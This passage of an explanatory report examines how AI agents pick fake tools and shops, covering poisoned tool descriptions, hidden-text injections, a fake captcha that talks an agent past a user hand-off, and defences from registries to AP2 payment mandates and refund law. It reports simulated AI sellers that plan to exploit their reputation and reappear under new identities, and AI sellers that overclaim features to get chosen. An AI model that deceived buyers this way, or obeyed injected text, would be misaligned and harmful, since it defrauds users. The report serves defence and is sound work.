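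An agent choosing between two database tools can't shut out their descriptions in the same way. The argument that these defences leave a gap has four premises:

1. A defence against prompt injection stops outside text from acting as a command.
2. An agent that compares offers must still use outside text as information about them.
3. The seller is often the only source of that information.
4. A false statement can change which offer looks best without commanding anything.

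An agent that never obeys outside instructions can therefore still choose an impostor because of its false description. This is consistent with the results for the models that resisted injected instructions but still chose ToolHijacker's fakes.

The most disputable premise is that the agent often has only the seller's claims to go on. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, show what can happen when this is true. They collected ten real tools that promised data from Amazon and ten that promised it from Instagram, and ran each one beforehand to learn which questions it could answer. An AI seller then rewrote each tool's description over many rounds, solely to get the tool selected more often. Two AI agents acted as buyers and saw only the descriptions, in a new random order each time.

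With the original descriptions, the buyers chose an Amazon tool that could answer the question 89% of the time. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, this fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. The sellers had copied one another and claimed so many features their tools lacked that the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. With four other models as sellers, the descriptions still made some unsupported claims, but far fewer, and the buyers did about as well as before.

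An agent could ignore sellers' claims and rely on verified fields and independent reviews. Tang and colleagues withheld vendor names and usage counts, so their experiment doesn't show whether such information would have protected the buyers. In preparing the experiment, they ran each tool on a standard set of tasks, in 300 runs per platform. A registry could do the same and publish the results in a field that sellers can't edit. The buyers would then have known what each tool returned. Such tests wouldn't expose a tool that does its job but secretly copies the user's data, as "postmark-mcp" did.

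Reviews are easier to exploit. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which buyers could judge AI sellers only by reputation. Every seller planned to exploit its reputation when the market was about to close, and 63% of checks found a plan to return under a new identity. These were intentions in a simulation, but people can use the same trick, so good reviews for past sales don't guarantee that the next one will be honest.

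An agent also has to tell a verified field from text that looks like one. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) added fake tools with labels such as "[official]" or "v2" to a pool of 300 tools. In each trial, an agent chose a tool ten times, and after each choice a program replaced the fakes with new ones adapted to that choice. The agent passed only if all ten tools it chose were suitable, which happened in at most about 20% of trials. This is a strict standard, since an agent that chose well 85% of the time would pass about 20% of trials if its choices were independent. The tested models were also small. Still, none of the five defences the researchers tried solved the problem.

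### Rewriting descriptions in neutral language

If praise in a tool's description sways an agent, the agent's software can remove the praise. Sneh and colleagues had each model rewrite all the tool descriptions in an objective style before choosing among five tools that could do the same job. They then let the attacker practise against agents that used this defence. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's tool. Without an attack, the models chose each tool about 20% of the time.

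| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, neutral rewriting | Attacker practised against rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34% | 27% | 34% |

On average, rewriting removed a little under half of the attacker's advantage over the 20% baseline, but only about a fifth once the attacker had prepared for it. It worked much better against a fixed sales pitch, cutting Grok 3 Mini's rate from 89% to 23%. The defence did not change the tools' names, so a persuasive name would survive. A false factual claim would also survive, because it can be restated in neutral language and still be false.

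All five tools could do the job, so the experiment couldn't show whether rewriting also removes details that agents need to find the best tool. Losing those details could be serious in a real registry, where a small difference in wording may be the only sign that a tool can't handle large files.

### Shuffling the list and choosing at random

Shuffling the list prevents any tool from always benefiting from a good position, but it doesn't remove a model's preference for certain tools. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models sets of five interchangeable tools and listed each set in five different orders. Averaged over those orders, the models still chose some tools more often than others. Between 25% and 37% of choices, depending on the model, would have had to go to different tools for all five to be chosen equally often.

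To remove that preference too, Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list every tool that could do the job, and then picked one at random. The list almost never contained an unsuitable tool, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two tools were suitable.

The researchers tested this method without an attacker. It could help against a fake with a carefully tuned description by making the choice random. Dai and colleagues' fake won 88.65% of the time against one genuine tool, and a random pick would reduce that to 50%. If the list always included the fake but left out the genuine tool 23% of the time, the fake would win about 61% of the time. An attacker could also publish more copies, as the ClawHavoc attackers did, to raise the odds that one is picked.

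Choosing at random also ignores useful information. This does little harm when the tools are interchangeable, but when one suitable tool is better than the others, the user will often get a worse one.

### Letting several models vote

An agent's software could ask several models and follow the majority. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote withstands an attack if more than half of the models do. It also reports that groups of models acting as judges resist prompt injection better than single models.

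Voting can also make things worse. Suppose three models make independent mistakes and each picks the fake with probability x. The majority then picks it with this probability:

**3x²(1 − x) + x³**

If three models vote independently and each picks the fake 30% of the time, the majority picks it 21.6% of the time. If each picks it 82% of the time, about the average for Dai and colleagues' fakes on models they hadn't tuned them for, the majority picks it 91% of the time. Voting should therefore help more with scam websites, which fooled each of Wu and colleagues' models less than half the time.

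In practice, models' mistakes aren't independent. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba mostly favoured the same tools. When models share a weakness, a vote among them adds less protection than the formula suggests.

Under a stricter rule, the agent would act only if all three models agreed. If each model independently picked the fake 30% of the time, all three would pick it in 2.7% of cases and the genuine tool in only 34%, leaving the user to decide the remaining 63%. Either rule requires three model calls instead of one.

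### Telling the agent to check

The easiest change is to add a warning to the user's request. Wu and colleagues added "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details." Across three models, the share of scam sites on which the agents took the final action fell by 24 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 4%. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible lowered the share by only one point.

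The warning also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed on legitimate sites by about three percentage points, a rough estimate because there were only 53 such sites. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common scams are. If 1% of 10,000 purchases took the agent to a scam site, the warning would prevent about 24 frauds and cause about 297 legitimate purchases to fail, or about 12 failed purchases for each fraud prevented. Many users would accept that, since they can usually complete a failed purchase themselves, but a shop that lost 3% of its sales might not.

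The sentence works partly because agents rarely investigate without it. In 492 cases where an agent fell for a scam, it opened an "About", terms, reviews or contact page only 13 times. In 220 of the 492 cases, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Most agents that proceeded after voicing a concern cited the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

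Users can also increase the risk by giving an agent too much freedom. In a shopping test reported in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), hidden instructions succeeded 78% of the time when the request authorised the purchase and included context that gave the agent more latitude, such as the user being in a hurry. Removing one of these elements lowered the rate to 66% or 61%, depending on which was removed, so more careful wording helped but most attacks still succeeded.

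### Do more capable models settle the matter?

Some models did very well in the purchase tests. Claude Opus never bought Manic's fake deal, and Claude Fable 5 left out a company it couldn't verify. But GPT-5 chose fake tools in up to 92% of Dai and colleagues' tests. The gap is weak evidence of which model is better, because the tasks differ in several ways.

The fake deal was obvious, and the fake company had no history for a model to find. Wu and colleagues also made sure that every scam site showed a clear warning sign before the agent could take the final action. In the tool tests, by contrast, the attacker had refined the fake's description until it read like a genuine one, and the agent had only the description to judge by. A shopping agent can also decline to buy, whereas an agent that rejects every database tool can't add the customers to the database.

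A fairer comparison would give the same models both tasks, with equally well-prepared fakes and the option to investigate or decline. Without such a test, the best evidence about recent models comes from Tang and colleagues' tool market, where the buyers ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even these buyers chose almost at random among the Amazon tools once the descriptions became alike.

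## Can an agent check who is behind an offer?

Proof of identity is harder to fake than a description. Ordinary code can check the proof, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. But "identity" covers several claims, and most available checks prove only the narrowest one.

### Four claims about a seller

Online proof of identity relies on pairs of keys. The owner keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. The private key produces a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. An agent buying Converse shoes might want to establish four things:

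1. This name belongs to this key: whoever signed the offer controls converse.com.
2. This key belongs to this organisation: the company Converse controls it.
3. This organisation is the one the user meant: the user wanted Converse's own shop.
4. The organisation deals honestly: it will send the shoes.

Suppose the Converse copy at converseshop.us.com has a valid web certificate, which lets a browser open a secure connection to it. To get an ordinary certificate, the site's owner only has to show that they control the address, for example by placing a file on the site. The certificate shows that the connection leads to converseshop.us.com, but not who runs the site, whether the user meant that shop or whether any shoes will arrive. The connection would encrypt the user's card number, but the fraudster would still receive it.

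Some certificate issuers also check the owner's legal name. That links the key to a company, but a fraudster can register a company too.

A "verified" badge can be just as limited. GitHub's *Applying for publisher verification for your organization* says that the check for marketplace apps establishes that GitHub can contact the publisher, and that the organisation uses two-factor login and controls its web domain. An agent would be wrong to take the badge as evidence that the app is harmless.

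The publisher of the malicious package "postmark-mcp" owned that name on npm but had no connection with the company Postmark, so confirming who owns a package name doesn't establish that they represent the company. Russell & Bromley's customers have a different problem, because the company they mean no longer has a website for an agent to check.

### Names that include their owner

In many registries, whoever registers a name first gets it. A registry can instead start every name with a prefix, called a namespace, that identifies the owner. The official Model Context Protocol registry, which was still in preview in November 2026, accepts two kinds of namespace. A developer who logs in to GitHub as "alice" can publish under io.github.alice, as in io.github.alice/weather-server. A company can publish under its web domain with the parts in reverse order, such as com.example for example.com.

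To prove it controls the domain, the company creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the domain's settings or in a file on its website. It then signs its login request with the private key. The registry fetches the public key from the domain and uses it to check the signature. A stranger can't pass this check without getting into the company's domain settings or website.

Glama's *Official MCP Registry server.json Requirements* (2026) says the registry also checks that publishers control the packages they list and that those packages come from trusted public registries. Under these rules, the maker of "postmark-mcp" could not have listed it under Postmark's domain. They could still have listed it under their own GitHub name and passed the package check, because they owned the package. A user or agent could have seen from the namespace that the tool came from someone else, but only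 if they knew to look for Postmark's domain.

Older registries work similarly. Sonatype's *Why are namespaces tied to DNS (or repository hosts)?* explains that namespaces on Maven Central, a registry for Java software, show users which libraries come from the project itself. The Snap Store, which distributes Linux apps, also runs a further check on apps that need special permissions. Snapcraft's *Process for performing Snap Publisher Vetting* says the publisher must add a random code to the original project's repository, which only someone with access to the real project can do. Similarly, SkillFence relied on a link that only Fitbit could place on its own website.

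### ClawHub's rules and a gap in them

ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc skills appeared, now has similar rules for plugins, which are code packages that extend OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a plugin's name can begin with its owner's name, as in @owner/package-name, and ClawHub rejects the plugin if the publisher doesn't have access to that owner's account. New releases of skills and plugins stay out of search results until automated security checks approve the exact files submitted. When users ask for a known OpenClaw plugin by its short name, they get the official one, and they have to type the full name to install someone else's version.

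ClawHub also rejects topic labels such as "official", "verified" and "trusted" on skills. This removes one way to fake a badge, but the rule alone wouldn't keep such words out of the description that an agent reads.

Rules like these work only if the registry enforces them. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found 23 plugins under @openclaw or @clawhub that belonged to unrelated accounts, about 4% of the 557 plugins with an owner in their name. All 23 could run code, and one was called @openclaw/security-gate. *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* (Help Net Security) explains that ClawHub's documentation already required the owner and the name to match, but the registry had not reserved the official names for every package already published. Manifold found no malicious code in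 the plugins. An unenforced rule can do more harm than no rule, because it gives people who have read it a reason to trust the name.

Even perfect enforcement would prove only which account published a plugin. Li and colleagues observe that no skill marketplace ties publishing to a verified identity, so an account with a company's name may belong to someone else.

### Keeping the version the user approved

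Li and colleagues point out that a user approves a skill as a whole, not a particular version of its contents. If an author or a thief later rewrites the instructions, the old approval still covers the new ones.

Version pinning detects changes to files after the user has approved them. The agent's software calculates a digest, a short fingerprint of the approved files, and recalculates it before each use. If even one character has changed, the digest will be different and the software will ask for approval again. The digest should cover the description as well as the code.

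For newer plugin packages, OpenClaw compares the downloaded file with ClawHub's digest and keeps a record for later updates. The comparison detects a file altered on its way from ClawHub, but asking the user again after a change is a separate step.

A registry can also check where each release came from. On ClawHub, a plugin's owner can name one GitHub repository and one automated release process that may publish new versions. GitHub then confirms the origin of each release with a signed statement. The owner no longer has to store a long-lasting ClawHub password in the repository, where a thief might find it.

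With pinning, the user would have had to approve the version of "postmark-mcp" that copied emails before an agent could use it. But the user might not have noticed the one added line of code, and people who get frequent approval requests may stop reading them. Those who ignore the requests will miss security fixes. Pinning also doesn't cover anything outside the pinned files. The operator of "money-radar", for example, could edit its online list of recommendations without changing the skill's digest.

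### A registry that only administrators can change

A company can avoid much of this by giving its agents a private list of approved tools. Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025), in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, designed a registry for this purpose. They define tool squatting as deceptively registering or describing a tool in order to mislead agents. In their design, only an administrator can add a tool or an agent, after a security review or approval by two people. An agent then gets a tool in four steps:

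1. The agent proves its own identity and searches the registry, which shows only the tools it is allowed to use.
2. The agent requests access to one tool. The registry checks the request against the company's rules, which can include a daily limit and a minimum trust score for the tool.
3. If the request passes, the agent receives a temporary credential that works only for that tool.
4. The registry logs the request and the result.

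The registry can also sign its descriptions so that agents can detect changes. This would help with one of the paper's examples, in which an employee edits the description of a sales-data tool to add that the tool also sends a copy of the data to a backup service, which belongs to an attacker. Agents that rely on the description send the data there.

The trust score depends on how current a tool's version is, whether its components have known vulnerabilities and how well its maker has fixed past problems. These are signs of good maintenance rather than honesty, so a new malicious tool built from up-to-date components could score well.

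In another example, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner that secretly adds backdoors to the company's software. The design assumes the administrator is trustworthy, so the main protection against this attack is optional approval by a second person.

Narajala and colleagues only propose the registry. They outline how to build a prototype but leave the exact trust score formula and simulated attacks to future work. Their claim that the registry would prevent common kinds of tool squatting therefore rests on reasoning about the design. That reasoning is convincing when it comes to outside attackers, who can't squat on names in a registry they can't write to. But someone has to review every tool, which is feasible for a company with a few dozen tools and much harder for a public registry with hundreds of thousands.

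### What agent-payment schemes prove

A payment scheme can prove to the seller that an agent has permission to buy, and it can prove to the agent who is selling. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the company announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, offers some proof in both directions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how a purchase works when the user is away:

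1. The user approves limits, such as which product to buy and how much to spend, on a screen that no language model controls. This creates a signed permission called an open mandate.
2. The agent chooses an offer, and the seller signs its contents, including the price.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact offer.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment credential.
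5. The seller checks that the agent has permission to buy these items, then takes the payment.

The mandates prove the agent's authority to the seller, and the seller's signature is meant to show the agent who made the offer. The signature's value depends on whose key produced it. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for communication between agents and shops, requires the company running the agent to verify the seller's signature before showing the offer to the user. The company gets the key from a file on the seller's own website.

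The owner of a fake shop such as converseshop.us.com could publish a key on its website, sign every offer and pass the check. Like a web certificate, the signature proves that the offer came from that address but doesn't prove that the address belongs to Converse. The signature also prevents the seller from changing the price unnoticed and gives both sides a record of what they agreed, which might help the user in a dispute.

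AP2 offers stronger protection by letting the user limit which sellers the agent can pay. In an example from its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent is allowed to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one named shop, for up to $200 and within an hour. The shop then offers them for $199.

The permission contains two lists of acceptable sellers. The seller has to check the list of allowed merchants, but a dishonest seller can ignore it. The credential provider checks the list of allowed payees before issuing the payment credential. The payee list is therefore more useful against a fake shop, because the shop doesn't control that check.

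The payee list has weaknesses too. Every entry needs an identifier and a name, but the website is optional. The check can stop a fake only if the identifier matches the account that will receive the money. The agent also drafts the list, so an agent that has mistaken the clone for Converse may put the clone on it. The user would then have to notice the mistake on the approval screen.

The best-known alternatives also date from 2025, and at launch their main identity features covered the agent or the payment rather than the seller. Visa presented its Trusted Agent Protocol as a way for shops to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots, and Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register before they can pay. Both identify the agent to the seller. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, the agent can pay with a token limited to one seller and a maximum amount. This stops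 other shops from reusing the token, but doesn't prove that the agent picked the right seller. Any of these companies may also screen the shops that join, and protection against fakes would then depend on how thorough the screening is.

*AGTP-MERCHANT* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a proposal for an internet standard, with no official standing), deals with the seller more directly. Sellers would register with the same platforms as agents, and an agent would verify the seller's identity immediately before each purchase and record the result. The reliability of that verification would depend on how carefully the platform had checked the seller at registration.

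### Objections to requiring proof

Small and new sellers could lose customers if agents dealt only with verified ones. Proving control of a name costs little, though, and the official MCP registry requires only a free GitHub account. Lists of approved sellers are a bigger obstacle, because a shop that opened last week won't be on them. AP2 partly solves this by letting the seller or the credential provider send a purchase back to the user, who can approve that specific offer. The new shop can then make the sale, but only if the user is available to approve it.

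Registries also gain power over the people who publish on them. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* allows ClawHub's staff to transfer, rename or hide a disputed listing after considering evidence such as project history, domain control and trademarks. The staff don't promise a name to everyone who can show a connection to it. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can automatically warn and then penalise publishers if it keeps detecting signs of abuse. Publishers can appeal, but a mistaken ban can cut them off from their users in the meantime. Namespaces that use web domains leave fewer decisions to the registry's staff, but publishers then depend on the companies that manage domains.

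Someone who steals a publisher's account passes every ownership check and, as Li and colleagues note, also gains access to everyone who has already installed the publisher's skills. The official MCP registry once let ordinary members of a GitHub organisation publish under its name, but now only owners can, which leaves fewer accounts worth stealing. An expired domain creates a similar risk because whoever registers it next can prove control of it. Pinning helps existing users in both cases because they keep the version they approved, but it doesn't protect new users.

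Two honest parties can also have the same name. Namespaces let both publish, and ClawHub lets different owners use the same internal name for their plugins, although a single OpenClaw installation can run only one of them. The agent still has to find out which one the user meant. Proof of ownership wouldn't have shown which antigravity-manager project the user wanted, because both owners could provide it. The agent should show the user both owners and ask which one they meant.

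### One purchase with every check in place

Suppose a user wants a pair of Converse shoes for up to $80, and Converse accepts AP2 payments. The agent first needs Converse's web address from a source that fake shops can't edit, such as the receipt for an earlier order. It proposes converse.com, and the user confirms the address and the $80 limit on the approval screen.

When an offer arrives, the agent's software checks that it comes from converse.com and verifies the signature with the key published there. Finally, the credential provider checks that the payee is Converse's own account and that the price is within the limit. The table shows how several kinds of fake would fare.

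| Attempted fraud | Result |
|---|---|
| A clone at converseshop.us.com signs its offer with its own key | The agent's software rejects it because the user approved a different address |
| A clone claims in its offer to be converse.com | The signature check fails because the clone doesn't have Converse's key |
| A clone gets the agent to skip both of those checks | The credential provider refuses because the clone's account isn't on the payee list |
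| Someone alters the price after Converse signs the offer | The signature no longer matches |
| The agent proposes the clone's address and the user approves it by mistake | The purchase goes through |
| A thief controls Converse's domain, key and payment account | The purchase goes through |

In this example, the agent can reject the clone mainly because the user confirmed the address. If the user had asked for the cheapest pair from any shop, there would be no approved address or payee list, and the clone could pass the remaining checks with its own valid signature. The agent would have to judge whether an unfamiliar shop was honest, and the user would depend on spending limits and refunds if the agent was wrong.

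## What limits the harm after an agent has chosen an impostor?

When an agent chooses a fake shop, the user may not have lost anything yet. The user can refuse to approve the payment, a limit on the agent's authority can keep the loss small, and a bank can sometimes return the money. Shutting down the fake shop usually happens too late to help that user, but it protects later users.

### Asking the user first

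In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, says early shopping agents can search, compare and start simple actions once the user confirms.

Agents don't consistently ask the user to confirm, as Guardio found when it tested Comet on a fake Walmart site. If the model decides when to ask, it may not ask when a fake has convinced it.

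An impostor can also persuade an agent not to check with the user. Guardio built a page with a checkbox that looked like a captcha, a test for telling people from machines. An agent should stop at a captcha and hand over to the user, but hidden text described this one as a special captcha that AI could solve. The agent clicked a button that downloaded a file. Guardio's file was harmless, but a criminal could have used malware. Software outside the model, such as AP2's approval screen, can require the user's confirmation every time.

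Users asked to confirm a purchase can catch a fake only if the screen shows them something suspicious. "Pay Converse $79?" repeats the agent's mistake. A screen that showed the address converseshop.us.com, with a notice that the user had never bought from it, would give them a reason to stop. When the impostor is a tool, there may be nothing to notice, since Dai and colleagues' best fakes looked genuine to people.

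Older research on phones and browsers suggests that people approve routine requests by habit but take rare warnings seriously. Android used to list an app's permissions before every installation, and Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings, and people clicked past fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. But those warnings appeared only on sites the browser's maker had already flagged as dangerous, and a new fake shop can easily go unflagged for a while. The CMA warns that people who delegate a lot may become worse at spotting an agent's errors, though it offers no measurements.

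An agent should ask the user to check only some purchases, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one purchase in 200 is from a fake shop, the user catches 30% of fakes when asked, and each fake costs $80. Asking then saves an average of $0.12 per purchase (0.005 × 0.30 × $80). If a check takes 15 seconds and the user values their time at $20 an hour, it costs about $0.08, so asking gains little, and even less once the user gets bored and stops looking. Among shops that are new to the user, perhaps one in 20 is fake, and asking would save $1.20 per purchase.

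These figures are invented, but *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, similarly recommends a pause for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods. It also concedes that having users review the terms before every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A spending limit works even if both the agent and the user miss the fraud. It should cover the total as well as each purchase:

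**greatest possible loss = the smaller of (limit per purchase × number of purchases) and the total limit**

With a limit of $80 per purchase, an agent that buys from fake shops five times before anybody notices can lose $400. Adding a total limit of $100 caps the loss at $100. Spending limits don't protect passwords or files, which need other restrictions.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves |
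|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Payments above the cap | Smaller payments, and theft of personal data |
| Single-use card number | Later charges to the same number | The first payment |
| Read-only access | Changing or deleting records | Copying them |
| Isolated execution | Theft of files and passwords elsewhere on the computer | Misuse of anything the tool needs for its job |

A single-use card would not have helped in F-Secure's test, because the agent gave away personal details rather than money. Keeping those details out of the agent's memory would have been better protection, since it didn't need them to buy a coat.

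Isolated execution means running software in a separate environment, such as a spare virtual machine, that can't reach the user's other files. The ClawHavoc malware would have found no saved passwords or cryptocurrency wallets there. But this protection would have failed if users had followed the skill's instructions and pasted the script into their own Terminal. Isolation would not have stopped "postmark-mcp", because its job required access to the emails it was secretly copying and the ability to send email to outside addresses.

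Several large American banks have gone further and stopped outside agents from making payments. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of them block agents that try to use a customer's login. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi still lets some services read account data. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise.

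These rules stop an agent from logging in and transferring money to a fraudster, but don't necessarily stop it from entering a saved card number at a fake shop. The banks may also have a commercial motive. According to Albu, lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more.

### Refunds in the United States

Whether an American shopper gets the money back depends heavily on how the agent paid. *The Next AI Frontier* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that federal law limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised charges, typically to $50. But under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin considers this definition broad enough that it arguably covers an agent that went beyond its instructions.

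A victim of a fake shop has a better argument, because Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, whether or not the agent had permission to buy them. Goodwin presents this mainly as a risk to honest merchants, who could lose money when customers merely regret an agent's choice, but a customer has a valid complaint if the shop never ships anything. The customer generally has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, so someone who rarely checks what their agent has bought could miss the deadline.

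Debit cards and bank transfers offer less protection. Regulation E covers them and defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by a person other than the consumer, without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave access, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. On Goodwin's reading, a payment by an agent with the user's login is therefore presumed authorised, even if the user never intended it.

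Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* notes that it is unclear whether an AI agent is a "person" under this rule. A consumer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to software. A bank could reply that, in that case, no other person initiated the transfer and the consumer made it using a tool. Alternatively, the company running the agent might count as the person. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to settle such questions by updating the rule. Its *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) argues that Regulation E would otherwise deny shoppers their usual dispute rights when an agent buys the wrong thing. Visa's and Mastercard's own rules, rather than Regulation E, let debit customers dispute undelivered goods too.

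Businesses have the least protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a business and its bank can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment.

Some banks have also rewritten their terms. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi now treats everything an outside agent does with a customer's access as the customer's own act, and holds the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, doesn't allow contracts to waive the rights it gives consumers, so Citi's terms can't cancel a refund that the Act guarantees. They could still discourage customers from asking for one. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports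 that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of existing consumer protection law.

### Refunds in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Ashurst explains that under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain the same rule. Banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

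A user can consent to payments in advance, so the dispute is about which payments a general instruction covers. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month without approving each purchase. If the agent spends £80 of that on shoes at a fake shop, the bank can argue that the payment was within the budget, and the user can argue that they consented to buying shoes from a real shop.

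*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British think tank RUSI, describes a small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster's invoice contains hidden text that makes the agent pay a new account. RUSI argues that permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. By that reasoning, a user who asks for the cheapest shoes from any shop has a weaker claim than one who names Converse.

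Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*. The rules require that the fraudster manipulated, deceived or persuaded a consumer, and RUSI points out that they don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives only software.

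Asking the user first could therefore affect whether they get a refund, as well as whether the fraud succeeds. A user who approves a transfer to a fake shop has clearly consented to it, which weakens a claim that the payment was unauthorised. But it strengthens a claim for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the fraudster has deceived a person and not only an agent.

The table shows how these rules would probably apply if an agent paid a fake shop and nothing arrived.

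| Payment | Most promising route | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Dispute for undelivered goods | Whether the user notices in time |
| US debit card | The card network's dispute process | Whether Regulation E gives any right to a refund |
| EU bank transfer | Refund for an unauthorised payment | What the user consented to |
| UK bank transfer | Reimbursement for APP fraud | Whether deceiving an agent counts |
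| UK credit card, item over £100 | Claim against the card company under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act | Whether an intermediary handled the payment |

Section 75 makes the card company jointly liable for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing up to £30,000. This liability depends on a legal link between the card company and the seller, which an intermediary can break.

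In Britain, HM Treasury asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents in its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed in October 2026. In November, the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities this could create, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026).

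### Can the user claim from the agent's provider?

If the bank won't pay, the user could blame the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin says that US payment law leaves such disputes to general legal principles, so the result would depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In the law firm's example, an agent books a flight with an impossibly short connection, and the user disputes the booking because the ticket implicitly had to be usable. It seems even more obvious that a purchase requires the shop to exist, but courts may disagree about whether the company is at fault when a fraudster fools its agent.

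The UK's Competition and Markets Authority considers it probably unlawful for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. That description fits an agent that favours its owner's partners better than one that makes an honest mistake.

Some payment firms offer protection voluntarily. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* reports that American Express has promised to back its customers' purchases through registered agents, but that the card networks haven't yet changed their general rules on who pays. PayPal says it judges disputes by whether the payment was authorised and the goods arrived, regardless of whether an AI was involved.

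### Taking the fake down

The US Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999 lets a trademark owner sue anyone who has a bad-faith intent to profit from its distinctive trademark and registers, trades in or uses a domain name identical or confusingly similar to it. The court can transfer the impostor's domain to the owner and award $1,000 to $100,000 per domain without proof of actual loss.

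The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) is usually faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. It covers .com and most other general endings. To win us-stussy.com, for instance, Stüssy would have to show three things:

1. The address is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
2. The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The registrant registered and is using it in bad faith.

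An independent panel can cancel or transfer the domain name, but can't award damages. A simple case at the World Intellectual Property Organization costs $1,500 and takes about two months. At 100 requests a day, the invented shoe shop that needed 1,250 requests to break even would do so in less than two weeks. Its owner could also register another domain name before the panel decided. Asking the hosting company to remove the site may be quicker.

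Both procedures apply only to domain names, so they can't recover a package name or a GitHub username. A brand may still have an ordinary trademark claim, or use the registry's own complaints process. But an attacker who registers the username that models wrongly guess for librepods may not be copying anyone's trademark.

Marketplaces also have legal duties to check sellers. Under the US INFORM Consumers Act, they must collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of anyone who makes at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. A fraudster selling $80 shoes could make 199 sales, worth $15,920, before reaching that threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act has no sales threshold. It requires marketplaces to get traders' identity and payment details before letting them sell, and to make best efforts to check those details, though the smallest marketplaces are exempt. Neither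 law requires anyone to check a seller who sells only through their own website.

### Whose confusion counts?

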